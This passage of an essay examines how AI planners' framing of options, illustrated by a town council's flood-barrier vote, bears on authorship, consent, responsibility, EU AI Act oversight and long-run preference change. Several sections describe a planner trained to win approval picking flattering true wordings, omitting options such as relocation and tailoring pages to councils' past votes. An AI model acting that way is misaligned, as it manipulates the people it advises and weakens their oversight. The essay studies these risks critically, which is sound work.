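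### Different wordings for different councillors

The clerk could randomly choose 12 councillors to receive a page with the wording "protects 9,000" and give the other 12 a page with "leaves 1,000 exposed". Comparing the two groups' votes would show whether the vote depends on the wording, and neither wording would reach the whole council.

Survey researchers routinely test the effect of wording by giving different respondents different versions of a question. In *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, which uses a survey in India, some older people gave their chances of surviving and others their chances of dying. The wording made no significant difference to how many of them answered.

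If the wording shifts approval from 70% to 50%, the barrier would get about 17 votes if everyone saw the favourable page, 12 if everyone saw the other page, and 14 or 15 with the mixture. The mixture makes the worst case milder, but the vote still depends on the wording.

With only 24 people, comparing the two groups' votes is a very weak way to measure a framing effect. The council could be reasonably confident of an effect only if the gap between the groups reached about 40 points, or five votes. Requiring a majority in both groups would also be unwise, because it would block many plans that had no framing problem. If each councillor had a 60% chance of approving under either wording, the barrier would win an ordinary vote about 79% of the time but a majority in both groups only 44% of the time. A split between the groups is better used as a reason to discuss the plan again, with everyone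 seeing both wordings.

### The flood decision, step by step

A council of 24 could combine the most useful of these procedures as follows. The times are rough guesses.

1. **Agree on the measures (45 minutes).** Before it asks for any options, the council chooses about five measures, such as households protected, who remains exposed, cost over 50 years, chance of failure and how hard the work would be to undo. It announces its standard of evidence and lists the decisions that must come back to it.
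2. **Write private notes (15 minutes).** Each councillor records a provisional view, the reason for it, an ideal budget and what would change their mind. The clerk keeps the notes away from the planner.
3. **Get the options in one table (two hours of staff time).** The planner proposes up to four options, including waiting for the seabed survey, and gives every figure in both frames. An engineer checks the figures.
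4. **Get a second summary (90 minutes of staff time).** A system from another developer receives the same files and measures but not the planner's draft. It lists every defence it considered, and the clerk marks each difference. If relocation appears on only one list, the planner has to explain why.
5. **Read both sides (35 minutes).** Councillors read the table, then a case for each option written or approved by somebody who favours it, and a short AI debate on the main disputed fact. Half of them get the cases in reverse order.
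6. **Vote in private (10 minutes).** Councillors reread their notes first. Those who have changed their minds write down why.
7. **Discuss and vote (45 minutes).** The clerk reports the private result and the reasons people gave for switching.

The private vote comes before the discussion because a group can talk its better-informed members out of a correct answer. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar judges, minority members switched to the majority's answer more often when the minority was right than when it was wrong. Among groups of people, weighted voting, in which some votes count for more than others, gave the most accurate results. It raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, although a council could hardly adopt it for the final vote.

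The steps don't randomize the wording because every councillor sees both frames, and 24 votes would be too few to measure much anyway. The combination is untested, and some steps may interfere with others. For example, a councillor who has written down a view may read the opposing case only to find fault with it.

Each councillor would spend two and a half hours, for a total of 60 hours, and staff would spend about half a day. That is reasonable for a $90 million barrier but far too much for a household budget. A council with only an hour should keep the agreed measures and the common table, which take little time and cover the decisions about method on which the Anthropic agents had the most influence. It could drop the debate first, because an engineer can often settle a disputed fact. For a spreadsheet, the user can name the one measure that matters before asking for a plan, then ask the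 planner what it left out.

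## Is the person who approves a framed option the author of the choice?

Even a council that follows all seven steps may approve a barrier that it would have rejected under another description. An approval can do four things, and a frame doesn't affect them all in the same way:

- **Causing the outcome:** the barrier goes up because the council voted for it. The planner's wording is also a cause if the vote would have gone the other way without it.
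- **Consenting:** the approval gives the contractor permission to do something that would otherwise be wrong, such as closing the harbour for two years. Philosophers call consent valid when it has this effect.
- **Being responsible:** the council has to answer for the barrier, so people can fairly ask for its reasons and blame it if they are bad.
- **Being the author:** the approval expresses the council's own values.

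Someone who signs a sales contract at gunpoint causes the sale without consenting to it. A driver who hits a cyclist while fiddling with the radio is responsible for the crash, though he didn't want it to happen. Similarly, a council could consent to a barrier and be responsible for it without being its author.

### The case against authorship

The argument that the council is not the author goes as follows:

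1. The council's approval depended on the frame.
2. The council neither chose the frame nor noticed it.
3. A choice that depends on a factor the chooser neither chose nor noticed does not express the chooser's values.
4. So the approval does not express the council's values, and the council is not its author.

Approval often doesn't depend on the frame. In the earlier example, up to 50 of the 70 councils that approve the barrier under the favourable wording would also have approved it under the other wording, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

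A council's decision can also depend on the frame even when most of its members' votes don't. Suppose 14 of 24 councillors vote for the barrier, but three of the 14 would have voted against it if they had read about the 1,000 exposed households. The barrier would then have lost by 13 votes to 11, although the other 21 councillors would have voted the same way under either description.

Twin sisters could make different choices because of framing alone. They have the same opinions, values and incomes, own identical houses, and receive the same offer of flood protection. One reads that the work keeps out nine floods in ten, and accepts. The other reads that it lets in one flood in ten, and declines. If their shared values favour one of these answers, the sister who gave the other answer made a choice that misrepresents her values. But their values may leave the question open, so that either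 answer is acceptable to them.

The argument therefore applies to refusals as much as approvals. A planner that dismissed a "yes" because of how the option was worded would have to dismiss a "no" for the same reason, and would be left with no instructions.

Suppose a minister's aide has written her briefing notes for ten years. She reads forty a week and couldn't say whether he described outcomes in today's note as lives saved or lives lost. But she picked him for his judgment, knows he is cautious about money, and can ask him why he left something out. Even if she didn't notice the frame, she chose this way of having options presented to her, so it seems right to call the decision hers.

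A minister would no longer be the author of her choice if her aide secretly favoured a contractor, or had tried a thousand sentences to find the one she couldn't resist, because she never agreed to either. A council also chooses its planner, but usually for its speed or engineering knowledge, and it can't have agreed to a bias it has never heard of. A council that sets the measures itself has a better claim to be the author, because it has chosen an important part of the frame.

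The most doubtful premise is that such a choice fails to express one's values. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* rejects a similar principle, that consent is invalid whenever it depends on an arbitrary influence. People agree to see friends, for example, because they happen to be in a good mood. A diner who orders the salad special would have ordered the steak if the waiter had mentioned that instead, but it would be absurd for the waiter to withhold the salad for that reason.

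The diner's case differs from the council's. She may like both salad and steak, and the waiter's remark only brought one of them to mind, whereas the council would give opposite answers about the same barrier. The paper grants that a narrower principle, covering only influences that ought to be irrelevant to the decision, is more plausible. But it objects that this principle would let others override competent adults merely because they are irrational. That is a good reason not to declare their consent invalid, but it doesn't show that they authored their choices. A decision can fail to express someone's values even if nobody else may overrule it.

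*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* argues that rationality does not generally require people to ignore differences between logically equivalent descriptions. If a councillor took the word "protects" as a sign that the planner rated the barrier highly, her vote depended on what she thought was evidence. She was still reasoning from her own values, even if that evidence was worthless.

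The argument is more convincing if it covers only factors that the chooser would regard as irrelevant. Suppose a councillor approves the barrier, then learns that the planner could have written about the exposed households, and still agrees. She has noticed the frame and rejected the alternative, so the argument no longer applies to her. Her agreement isn't conclusive, because a first presentation can keep shaping how people think, as the ticked boxes did in the experiment on end-of-life forms. It counts for more if she has worked through the other description and can explain why it doesn't change her mind.

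### Is the consent still valid?

In the standard case, a patient agrees to surgery when the doctor reports a 90% survival rate, but would have refused if the doctor had reported a 10% mortality rate. The philosopher Jason Hanna argues that, paradoxically, she has both waived her right not to undergo the operation, because she agreed under one relevant description, and kept that right, because she would have refused under another. He concludes that framing invalidates consent and that consent may matter less than people think.

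In *Consent's Been Framed* (2015), Chwang compares framing with ignorance. Someone can validly consent to buy a bicycle without knowing the risk of injury. His consent is also valid if he buys it after hearing that 90% of riders are satisfied, even if he would have refused after hearing that 10% are not. Chwang suggests that medicine has stricter standards because the stakes are usually higher and patients can't easily check what the doctor tells them. He argues that where ignorance invalidates consent, framing does too, because a patient who reasons inconsistently is less able to choose for herself. A council considering a $90 million barrier on a planner's advice also faces high stakes and can't easily check what it is told.

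But a patient who hears "90% survival" can work out the other figure, unlike a patient who was never told the risk. Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, argues that consent is not invalid merely because a person is prone to choose differently under an equivalent frame. He allows that one of the frames might leave people with a poorer understanding, and so may not be an adequate description on its own. On this view, the council's consent would be defective if "protects 9,000" led it to believe that the other households were safe, but not merely because it would have voted differently after reading another page.

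Gelinas's view is more practical. If any possible reversal cancelled consent, a contractor with a signed approval could never know whether it had permission to start. But Chwang's remedy is worth adopting even if he is wrong about when consent is valid. He wants doctors to try to remove the framing effect, and thinks an honest attempt may be enough if the effect persists. He cites a study in which the effect disappeared when people filled in a questionnaire on the pros and cons of their treatment options and the information that mattered most to them.

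Chwang also explains why a planner can't replace the council's answer with a prediction that the council would have approved if it were immune to framing. Nobody can easily check such a prediction, and a surgeon normally may not operate on an uninformed patient just because she would have agreed if she had known the facts. It is better to ask whether the council would also approve under the other description. If it would, then by definition its approval did not result from that framing effect.

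### What makes a choice one's own?

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) ties ownership of an action to the person's attitude toward the desire behind it. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that craving. If he smokes anyway, he acts on a desire that he rejects. Suppose a council approves an AI planner's option because it wants to protect as many homes as possible. On Frankfurt's account, the council is the author of that choice if it endorses this wish, even if the planner's wording made the wish more prominent.

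*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* uses this kind of account to defend doctors who frame. If the patient wants above all to live, a doctor who describes the surgery in terms of survival helps her act on that wish. This defence works only if the doctor knows what the patient wants. If the planner had equally good information about what the town wanted, the council's approval would be little more than a formality.

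The frame can also shape the reflection that is supposed to confirm the choice. Gerald Dworkin's theory of autonomy therefore also requires that other people did not produce the person's reflective attitudes by manipulation or deception. John Christman asks how the desire arose, and whether the person would have resisted that process if she had paid attention to it. A councillor who learns that the planner searched a thousand wordings may still want the barrier but object to how she came to want it. Frankfurt's account would treat these two reactions alike, but for Christman the objection counts against her autonomy even though she still wants the barrier.

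Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) looks beyond the chooser's attitudes. In his account, an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. A planner that leaves relocation off the list threatens the range of options, and carefully rewording the remaining options doesn't fix that. Independence concerns other people's wills. If wind blew a page of the report into the harbour, the councillors would be as badly informed as if someone had removed it, but they wouldn't be subject to anyone's will.

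Under Frankfurt's account, a council with a clear purpose can easily be the author of a framed approval, but under Raz's it may not be if someone else selected the options for their own purpose. Both ideas seem to matter, since the council can approve a plan that reflects what it cares about from options the planner narrowed for purposes of its own. The council is then the author of the approval but only partly the author of the plan.

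### From framing to manipulation

*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* follows a survey by Robert Noggle (2020) in setting out three main philosophical views of manipulation: it bypasses a person's reasoning, tricks them into a mistake such as a false belief, or pressures them without quite forcing them. In reply, it argues that ordinary moral appeals to emotion also work partly outside reason, that a true statement that leads someone to what they want plants no false belief, and that gentle pressure is often harmless. It concludes that if framing is manipulative at all, it is not wrong in a way that invalidates consent.

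Another account fits AI planners more closely. In *Online manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as a hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. By this definition, a planner manipulates councillors if it knows they tend to follow the first figure and picks that figure accordingly without telling them, but not if it announces its recommendation and its reasons. Whether the planner has wronged the council therefore depends largely on its openness, even if the council votes the same way in both cases.

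Michael Klenk thinks that manipulation need not be hidden. In his view, manipulators are careless about reasons. They choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see what matters. This description fits a planner trained to win approval fairly well. Suppose the planner has learned to write "protects" because that word gets barriers approved. The word is true and in plain sight, and no one deceived the council, but the training didn't select the word for what it would help the council understand. If the planner wrote "protects" only because a template asked for a short summary, the same sentence would probably not be manipulative on any of these accounts.

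It is unclear whether a language model has the aims that these accounts attribute to a manipulator. The developer does have aims, so one can apply Klenk's test to the developer and ask why the training rewarded approval and whether anyone checked the effect on users' understanding. An auditor could answer these questions from training and test records without settling whether the model has aims.

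### If all choices are framed

Someone defending the planner can reply that no presentation is neutral. If framing destroyed authorship, nobody would ever have been the author of a choice, which is hard to believe. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* makes a more careful version of this argument about doctors. If a doctor will influence the patient with either frame, the influence is equally wrong in both cases, so its wrongness can't be a reason to choose one frame over the other. The doctor should therefore use the frame that serves the patient.

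Noggle's survey includes a story that seems to count against this. On a subway car so crowded that everyone bumps into someone, Jones deliberately bumps a rival job candidate out of the door so that he will be late for his interview. That some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse it. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* replies that Jones should have bumped people harmlessly or helpfully, so the story only shows that one shouldn't influence people towards harm. This is convincing for a patient who wants to live, but it gives a flood planner little guidance, because the council has to decide whether the barrier or relocation would be better for the town.

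Human advisers frame too, so an AI planner needs separate treatment only if it differs from them in some way that matters.

Suppose 1,000 towns each hire their own adviser, and half the advisers write that a barrier "protects 9,000" while the other half write that it "leaves 1,000 exposed". If 70% of towns approve the first wording and 50% approve the second, about 600 towns build barriers. If all 1,000 towns use one planner that always chooses the same wording, about 700 or about 500 build them, depending on the wording. Each council is still as much the author of its decision, but the total now depends on one system's wording, so it is weaker evidence of what towns in general want.

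An AI planner can compare more wordings than any aide and could fit them to each council's past votes. Defenders of nudging usually stress that people can easily choose otherwise, but this is less convincing if a system responds to a refusal by immediately rearranging the next page. Few councillors also have as much experience with AI planners as the minister has with persuasive people.

An aide who describes an option with the word "protects" can explain why he chose it, lose his job over it, and feel ashamed. An AI planner can also explain its wording, but the explanation may not describe what caused the word to appear. However, someone can rerun the planner with the costs and benefits swapped, or read every draft it saved, neither of which is possible with an aide. A planner loses this advantage if its operator keeps no records.

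A shared planner therefore differs from a human adviser mostly in degree. But no one can answer for a particular sentence the planner writes, which is closer to a difference in kind and makes the council's responsibility harder to assess.

### Who answers for the approval?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". When a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, so blaming them may seem unfair. Its users didn't decide what it would do either. If no one foresaw that the planner would describe every barrier as protecting people, perhaps no one is responsible for that description.

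The gap looks smaller when we consider the decisions people made before the council saw the options. Developers built the system and chose what to reward, and they or others selected its data. Someone decided which parts of the presentation it could vary, and the town chose to use it for flood defence. None of them chose the word "protects", but a developer who rewards approval can expect some kind of flattering description. People are often responsible for a predictable type of result even if they didn't foresee the particular case. A brewery that pays its drivers by the delivery bears some responsibility when they speed, even if it couldn't have predicted which driver or which street.

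The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that a human operator with little control over an automated system will take the blame when it fails. She calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, because the operator protects the system and its makers as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. An approver could easily become one. If the barrier fails, the developer can point to the council's signature. The council's own records may not help it, since analysts in the farm trial who were asked to justify their choices seldom mentioned the agent that had shaped those choices.

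The council isn't blameless merely because the planner influenced it. It could have asked for the options the planner dropped. A fair division would depend on who could most easily have prevented each fault:

| What the town later complains of | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The planner describes every barrier in flattering terms | The developer, who chose what to reward and could have tested for it |
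| The list left out relocation | The developer, and the council if it never asked what was missing |
| A cost figure was false | The developer and the engineer who checked the table |
| Nobody read past the first line | The councillors |
| The council weighed both options and chose the barrier | The council |

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, an idea that grew out of debates about autonomous weapons. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people it serves and to the relevant facts. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

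The council's signature guarantees neither tracking nor tracing. If the planner would propose the barrier whatever the town cared about, the plan does not track the town's reasons, even though the council approved it. The council can test this by telling the planner to put the most exposed households first and seeing whether the proposal changes. The approval does not track the council's reasons if rewording the options would reverse it while those reasons stayed the same. Tracing can fail because no one person understands both the planner and the town. The developer may understand how the planner words its options without knowing the town, while the councillors know the town but assume the wording is neutral. The town could appoint an officer who knows both well enough to answer for the result.

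### What European law expects of the approver

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to build systems that it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions this danger especially for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as a planner does.

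These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For systems built into products, Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 August 2028. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff, so organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

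A planner that shortlists job applicants for a manager to approve would normally fall under Article 14. The flood planner may well fall outside it, because advising a council on what to build differs from running a safety system.

The manager could have every ability on Article 14's list and still not know how else the planner could have described the applicants. A true but favourable description is not a malfunction, and the manager could interpret it correctly. The article does not expressly require the system to show the applicants it dropped or a second description of those it kept. Awareness of automation bias is useful, but warning people about an influence tends to leave much of it in place.

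Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation, and this ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Article 113*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. On that reading, the law relies on something close to authorship.

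*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the prohibition applies only if all of its conditions hold. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

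An accidental frame would not count as a purposeful technique. A wording that training selected because it wins approval is harder to classify, since the technique must be purposeful even though the distortion need only be an effect. Even if such wording qualified, most framed approvals would escape the ban because they cause no significant harm. The agents in the farm trial moved analysts between equally defensible options, and a council steered towards a barrier over relocation might be unable to show harm if both plans were sound.

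The law therefore deals mainly with harmful manipulation and with the approver's power to refuse. It does little for an approver who could have refused but never learned that the plan could be described another way. The people writing the technical standards for Article 14 could address this by requiring high-risk systems to list the serious options they dropped and to give important figures in both frames.

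## What could decades of AI-framed choices do to what people want?

An AI planner that sways a council's vote on one barrier may not change the council's values, but swaying hundreds of votes could. No experiment could yet have tracked this over decades, because AI chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022. Predictions therefore rest on older research about how choices change people, AI experiments lasting from a few minutes to a few months, and models that include numbers nobody has measured.

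### How choosing changes preferences

People often work out what they want while they are choosing. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one. Someone with a settled ranking would have favoured the same bet both times. One explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds and pricing draws attention to the dollar amounts, so each question helps shape the preference it is meant to measure. A council that has never thought about relocation may also form its view while reading the AI planner's options, and still hold that view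 at the next vote.

Choosing an option may also make people like it more. In the standard test, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected one's down. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain that experiments had repeated this result for 50 years before Chen and Risen pointed out a serious flaw. Ratings are imprecise, so a councillor who gives a barrier and a sea wall 6 out of 10 each may like the barrier slightly more. She will then probably choose the barrier and rate it more favourably the second time, even if her tastes never changed. A sound test therefore needs a comparison group that gives both ratings before choosing. Enisman and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments that avoided the flaw and still found a change,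 so the effect is probably real, though the older experiments exaggerated it.

People can even give reasons for choices they never made. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people picked their favourite jam, researchers secretly switched the jars, and the participants then justified choosing the jam they hadn't picked. The paper's explanation is that people infer their preferences from what they seem to have chosen. If so, a council that approved a barrier because of the word "protects" might later conclude that it has always cared most about the number of households protected.

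Habits can form without such reasoning, and they can last for decades. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow studied Americans who had moved between states with different favourite grocery brands. About 60% of the gap between a newcomer's purchases and the local pattern closed immediately. The remaining gap took more than 20 years to halve.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster described another kind of change, in which people stop wanting what is unavailable and don't notice that they have adjusted. He called the result an adaptive preference, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster suggested that preferences gained by learning should survive a change of circumstances, whereas adaptive ones tend to reverse. If planners left relocation off every list for 20 years, a town might come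 to think the idea absurd. One test of whether that view was adaptive would be to put relocation back on the list and see whether the town's interest returns.

### Does a lasting choice mean a lasting preference?

Savings plans provide some of the longest records of what defaults do. Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of similar employees who had joined earlier and had to sign up.

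*When Nudges Are Forever* (Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu, 2018) followed Sweden's national pension plan from its launch in 2000 and found that the effects of the original default lasted almost two decades. Most savers who started in the default fund stayed there, and few reacted when its managers began investing with borrowed money. That looks more like inertia than a preference, because savers who had come to want the original fund would have had a reason to leave once it changed.

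Defaults can also matter less over a working life than they do in the first year. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine American savings plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income. Many people withdraw their savings when they change jobs.

Savers can forget that their pension exists, which helps the default persist but gives it little chance to change what they value. An AI planner's framing has more chances to change what a council values because the council reads the planner's words before every vote, but the savings studies can't show how often it does.

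### Minutes and weeks with an AI system

Early experiments on AI and opinion used writing assistants. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant that the researchers had steered towards one side. According to Newswise, people with a steered assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side. They were also more likely to express the same view in a survey afterwards, and most did not notice the bias. The researchers did not yet know how long the effect lasted.

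*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that attitudes shifted again in two more experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

These assistants pushed a position, as a planner with a strong lean might. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) instead tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The study had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas and fill in a questionnaire about their own values. Some first talked with one of the models for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed text that drew on all three.

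The conversations shifted people's priorities by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, towards personal interests and away from concern for others and for tradition. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. Although people moved in the same direction, neither their values nor their advice became detectably more alike.

The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgment persisted after 14 to 16 days among the 47 people who returned. Rahman and colleagues write that the chats in this research lasted five minutes and that neutral chats produced no change. The sample is small, and two weeks is a short test of whether a change lasts.

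A shift that fades within an hour could still affect every decision if people consult an AI system before each one. They may also consult it more readily over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, and felt closer to it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI system were more likely to choose AI over a person the next time, though the researchers asked immediately afterwards.

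### Small edits in a large network

People influence one another, so a small push on each person can produce a larger shift in a population. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics and asked for new or improved posts that preserved the original meaning. The models still shifted the stance in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different developers mostly leaned the same way, as they often do in analysis and coding.

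The researchers then modelled a social network in which each person's opinion is repeatedly updated to a mix of their original opinion and the posts they read. An AI system edits the posts, keeping a fraction m of the writer's opinion and replacing the rest with its own. In the simplest version, everyone gives the same weight, λ, to their original opinion, and influence between people is balanced. The long-run shift in average opinion is then the AI's one-off effect multiplied by

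(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

If people give 30% weight to their original opinions and the AI keeps 90% of each post's opinion, the multiplier is 1.9. If they give only 10% weight, it is 4.7. The same edit therefore has a much larger effect on a population without firm views. In simulations using a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% using AI to edit their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect.

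Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the models' edits but simulated the people. In their simulation, each person's original opinion also keeps pulling them back indefinitely, which is why the average opinion settles. This indefinite pull becomes less plausible over decades, because children growing up in the network would start from the shifted opinions.

The direction of the push may also change over time. When the researchers recreated a feature on X that explains posts, they found that the company's model, Grok, echoed anti-abortion posts more often than posts supporting abortion rights. They traced the imbalance to one instruction about challenging mainstream narratives, and without it the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. An operator could similarly reverse a planner's lean by changing a sentence, and pushes that reversed every few years would largely cancel out.

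### One week of conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that people are handing their values over to AI systems. The researchers, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, had AI models rate each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, to replace the user's value judgments with the AI's, or to take over decisions that depended on the user's values.

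Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those on software development. In the worst cases, users repeatedly asked the AI to judge their partners morally and accepted its judgments without giving reasons of their own.

The study also looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actions that users had taken against their own values in 0.018%. It found no distorted value judgments, but this is weak evidence that there weren't any, because the method could detect one only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed gradually over five years would have nothing to report, and the researchers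 could not follow a user from one conversation to the next.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. The users giving feedback may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users also rated these conversations more positively than average, so a developer that trained on such ratings alone could make the behaviour more common.

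### A toy model of 30 years

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose half of all towns would choose a barrier over relocation if they read balanced descriptions. Each year of favourable wording raises that share by 0.5 percentage points, and a fixed part of the accumulated shift fades each year. With a yearly push p and a fading rate f, the shift after t years is

(p / f) × (1 − (1 − f)^t)

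If 5% of the shift fades each year, it reaches 7.9 points after 30 years and eventually levels off at 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 points. If only 1% fades each year, it reaches 13 points after 30 years and eventually levels off at 50 points, when every town would prefer the barrier.

The fading rate therefore matters as much as the push, and short experiments reveal the least about it. If preferences about flood defences faded as slowly as the brand habits in the migration study, where half the remaining gap took 20 years to close, the rate would be about 3.4% a year. The shift would then reach 9.5 points after 30 years and level off at about 15. If preferences faded as quickly as the shift in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, almost no shift would accumulate.

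If developers train each new planner on the approvals that earlier planners obtained, the planner learns to describe barriers more favourably as more towns come to prefer them, so the yearly push grows with the shift. If each point of shift adds g points to the next year's push, only f − g slows the growth. The table uses a push of 0.5 points and fading of 5%.

| Extra yearly push for each point of shift | Shift after 30 years | Shift after 60 years | Long-run result |
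|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 9.5 | Levels off at 10 |
| 0.03 | 11.4 | 17.6 | Levels off at 25 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 30 | Grows by 0.5 a year |
| 0.07 | 20 | 57 | Grows faster each year |

The shift no longer levels off once the feedback is at least as large as the fading rate. If only 1% fades each year, feedback of 0.01 is enough. The 57-point shift in the last row is impossible because it would take the share of towns favouring the barrier from 50% to 107%. In reality, the push would weaken as fewer towns remained to be persuaded, so the model can predict when a shift will keep growing but not how large it will finally be.

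### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, found a similar threshold in a model of beliefs. They define lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or vanish. In their model, many people and one AI system estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes private observations and also listens to the AI, which learns from everyone's stated beliefs. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own opinions twice when the AI repeats them.

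Suppose there are N agents in total, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of a, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of b. When one person becomes more confident by one unit, the AI's confidence rises by a, and each of the N − 1 people then becomes more confident by a × b. Their combined confidence therefore rises by another (N − 1) × a × b units. If this number is below 1, the effect shrinks with each round and the group converges on the truth, but if it is above 1, the group becomes ever more certain of a false value. With 100 people and one AI, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1, although people may give less weight to an adviser that averages many people's opinions.

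The model is about facts, but a town's preference for barriers isn't true or false. Lock-in of preferences would mean that hardly anyone still considered the alternatives, and that the planner treated the agreement on barriers as evidence that towns want them.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 AI agents stood in for people and repeatedly consulted an AI authority. The agents' opinions clustered near one extreme on all four topics. This clustering may partly reflect how language models respond to an authority's summary, which could differ from how people respond.

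Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models. After new model versions arrived, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards. Over the whole year, the variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers compared the most active users with themselves over time, all six measures of variety fell after new versions, but only two declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

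### Should earlier or later preferences count?

If an AI planner can change what a town wants, a developer who tells it to satisfy the town has to specify which of the town's preferences count, present or future. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes them, he rates each further showing at +100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings he gives at the time breaks even at the second showing and comes out ahead at the third. By that objective, it should convert him, although he would object now.

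Serving only the preferences he starts with has the opposite fault. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Five of them could apply to a planner:

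| Preferences the planner serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the town holds at each moment | Rewards making the town easier to please |
| Those the town ends up with | Gives the original preferences no say |
| Those the town started with | Can prevent the town from learning |
| Those the town would have had without the planner | Gives up improvements the planner could have helped with |
| All of them, by doing better than inaction by every version of the town's preferences | May permit only inaction |

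Several of these objectives need a baseline, which Carroll and colleagues define as how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe this for a single town. They also point out that two situations with the same mathematical structure can call for different verdicts. A student who dislikes music lessons at first and later values them may have the same ratings as Bob, yet most people would approve of the lessons.

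The philosopher Richard Pettigrew addresses the same problem for human decisions in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He argues that a person whose values will change should weigh the values of past, present and future selves together, and that people may reasonably weight them differently.

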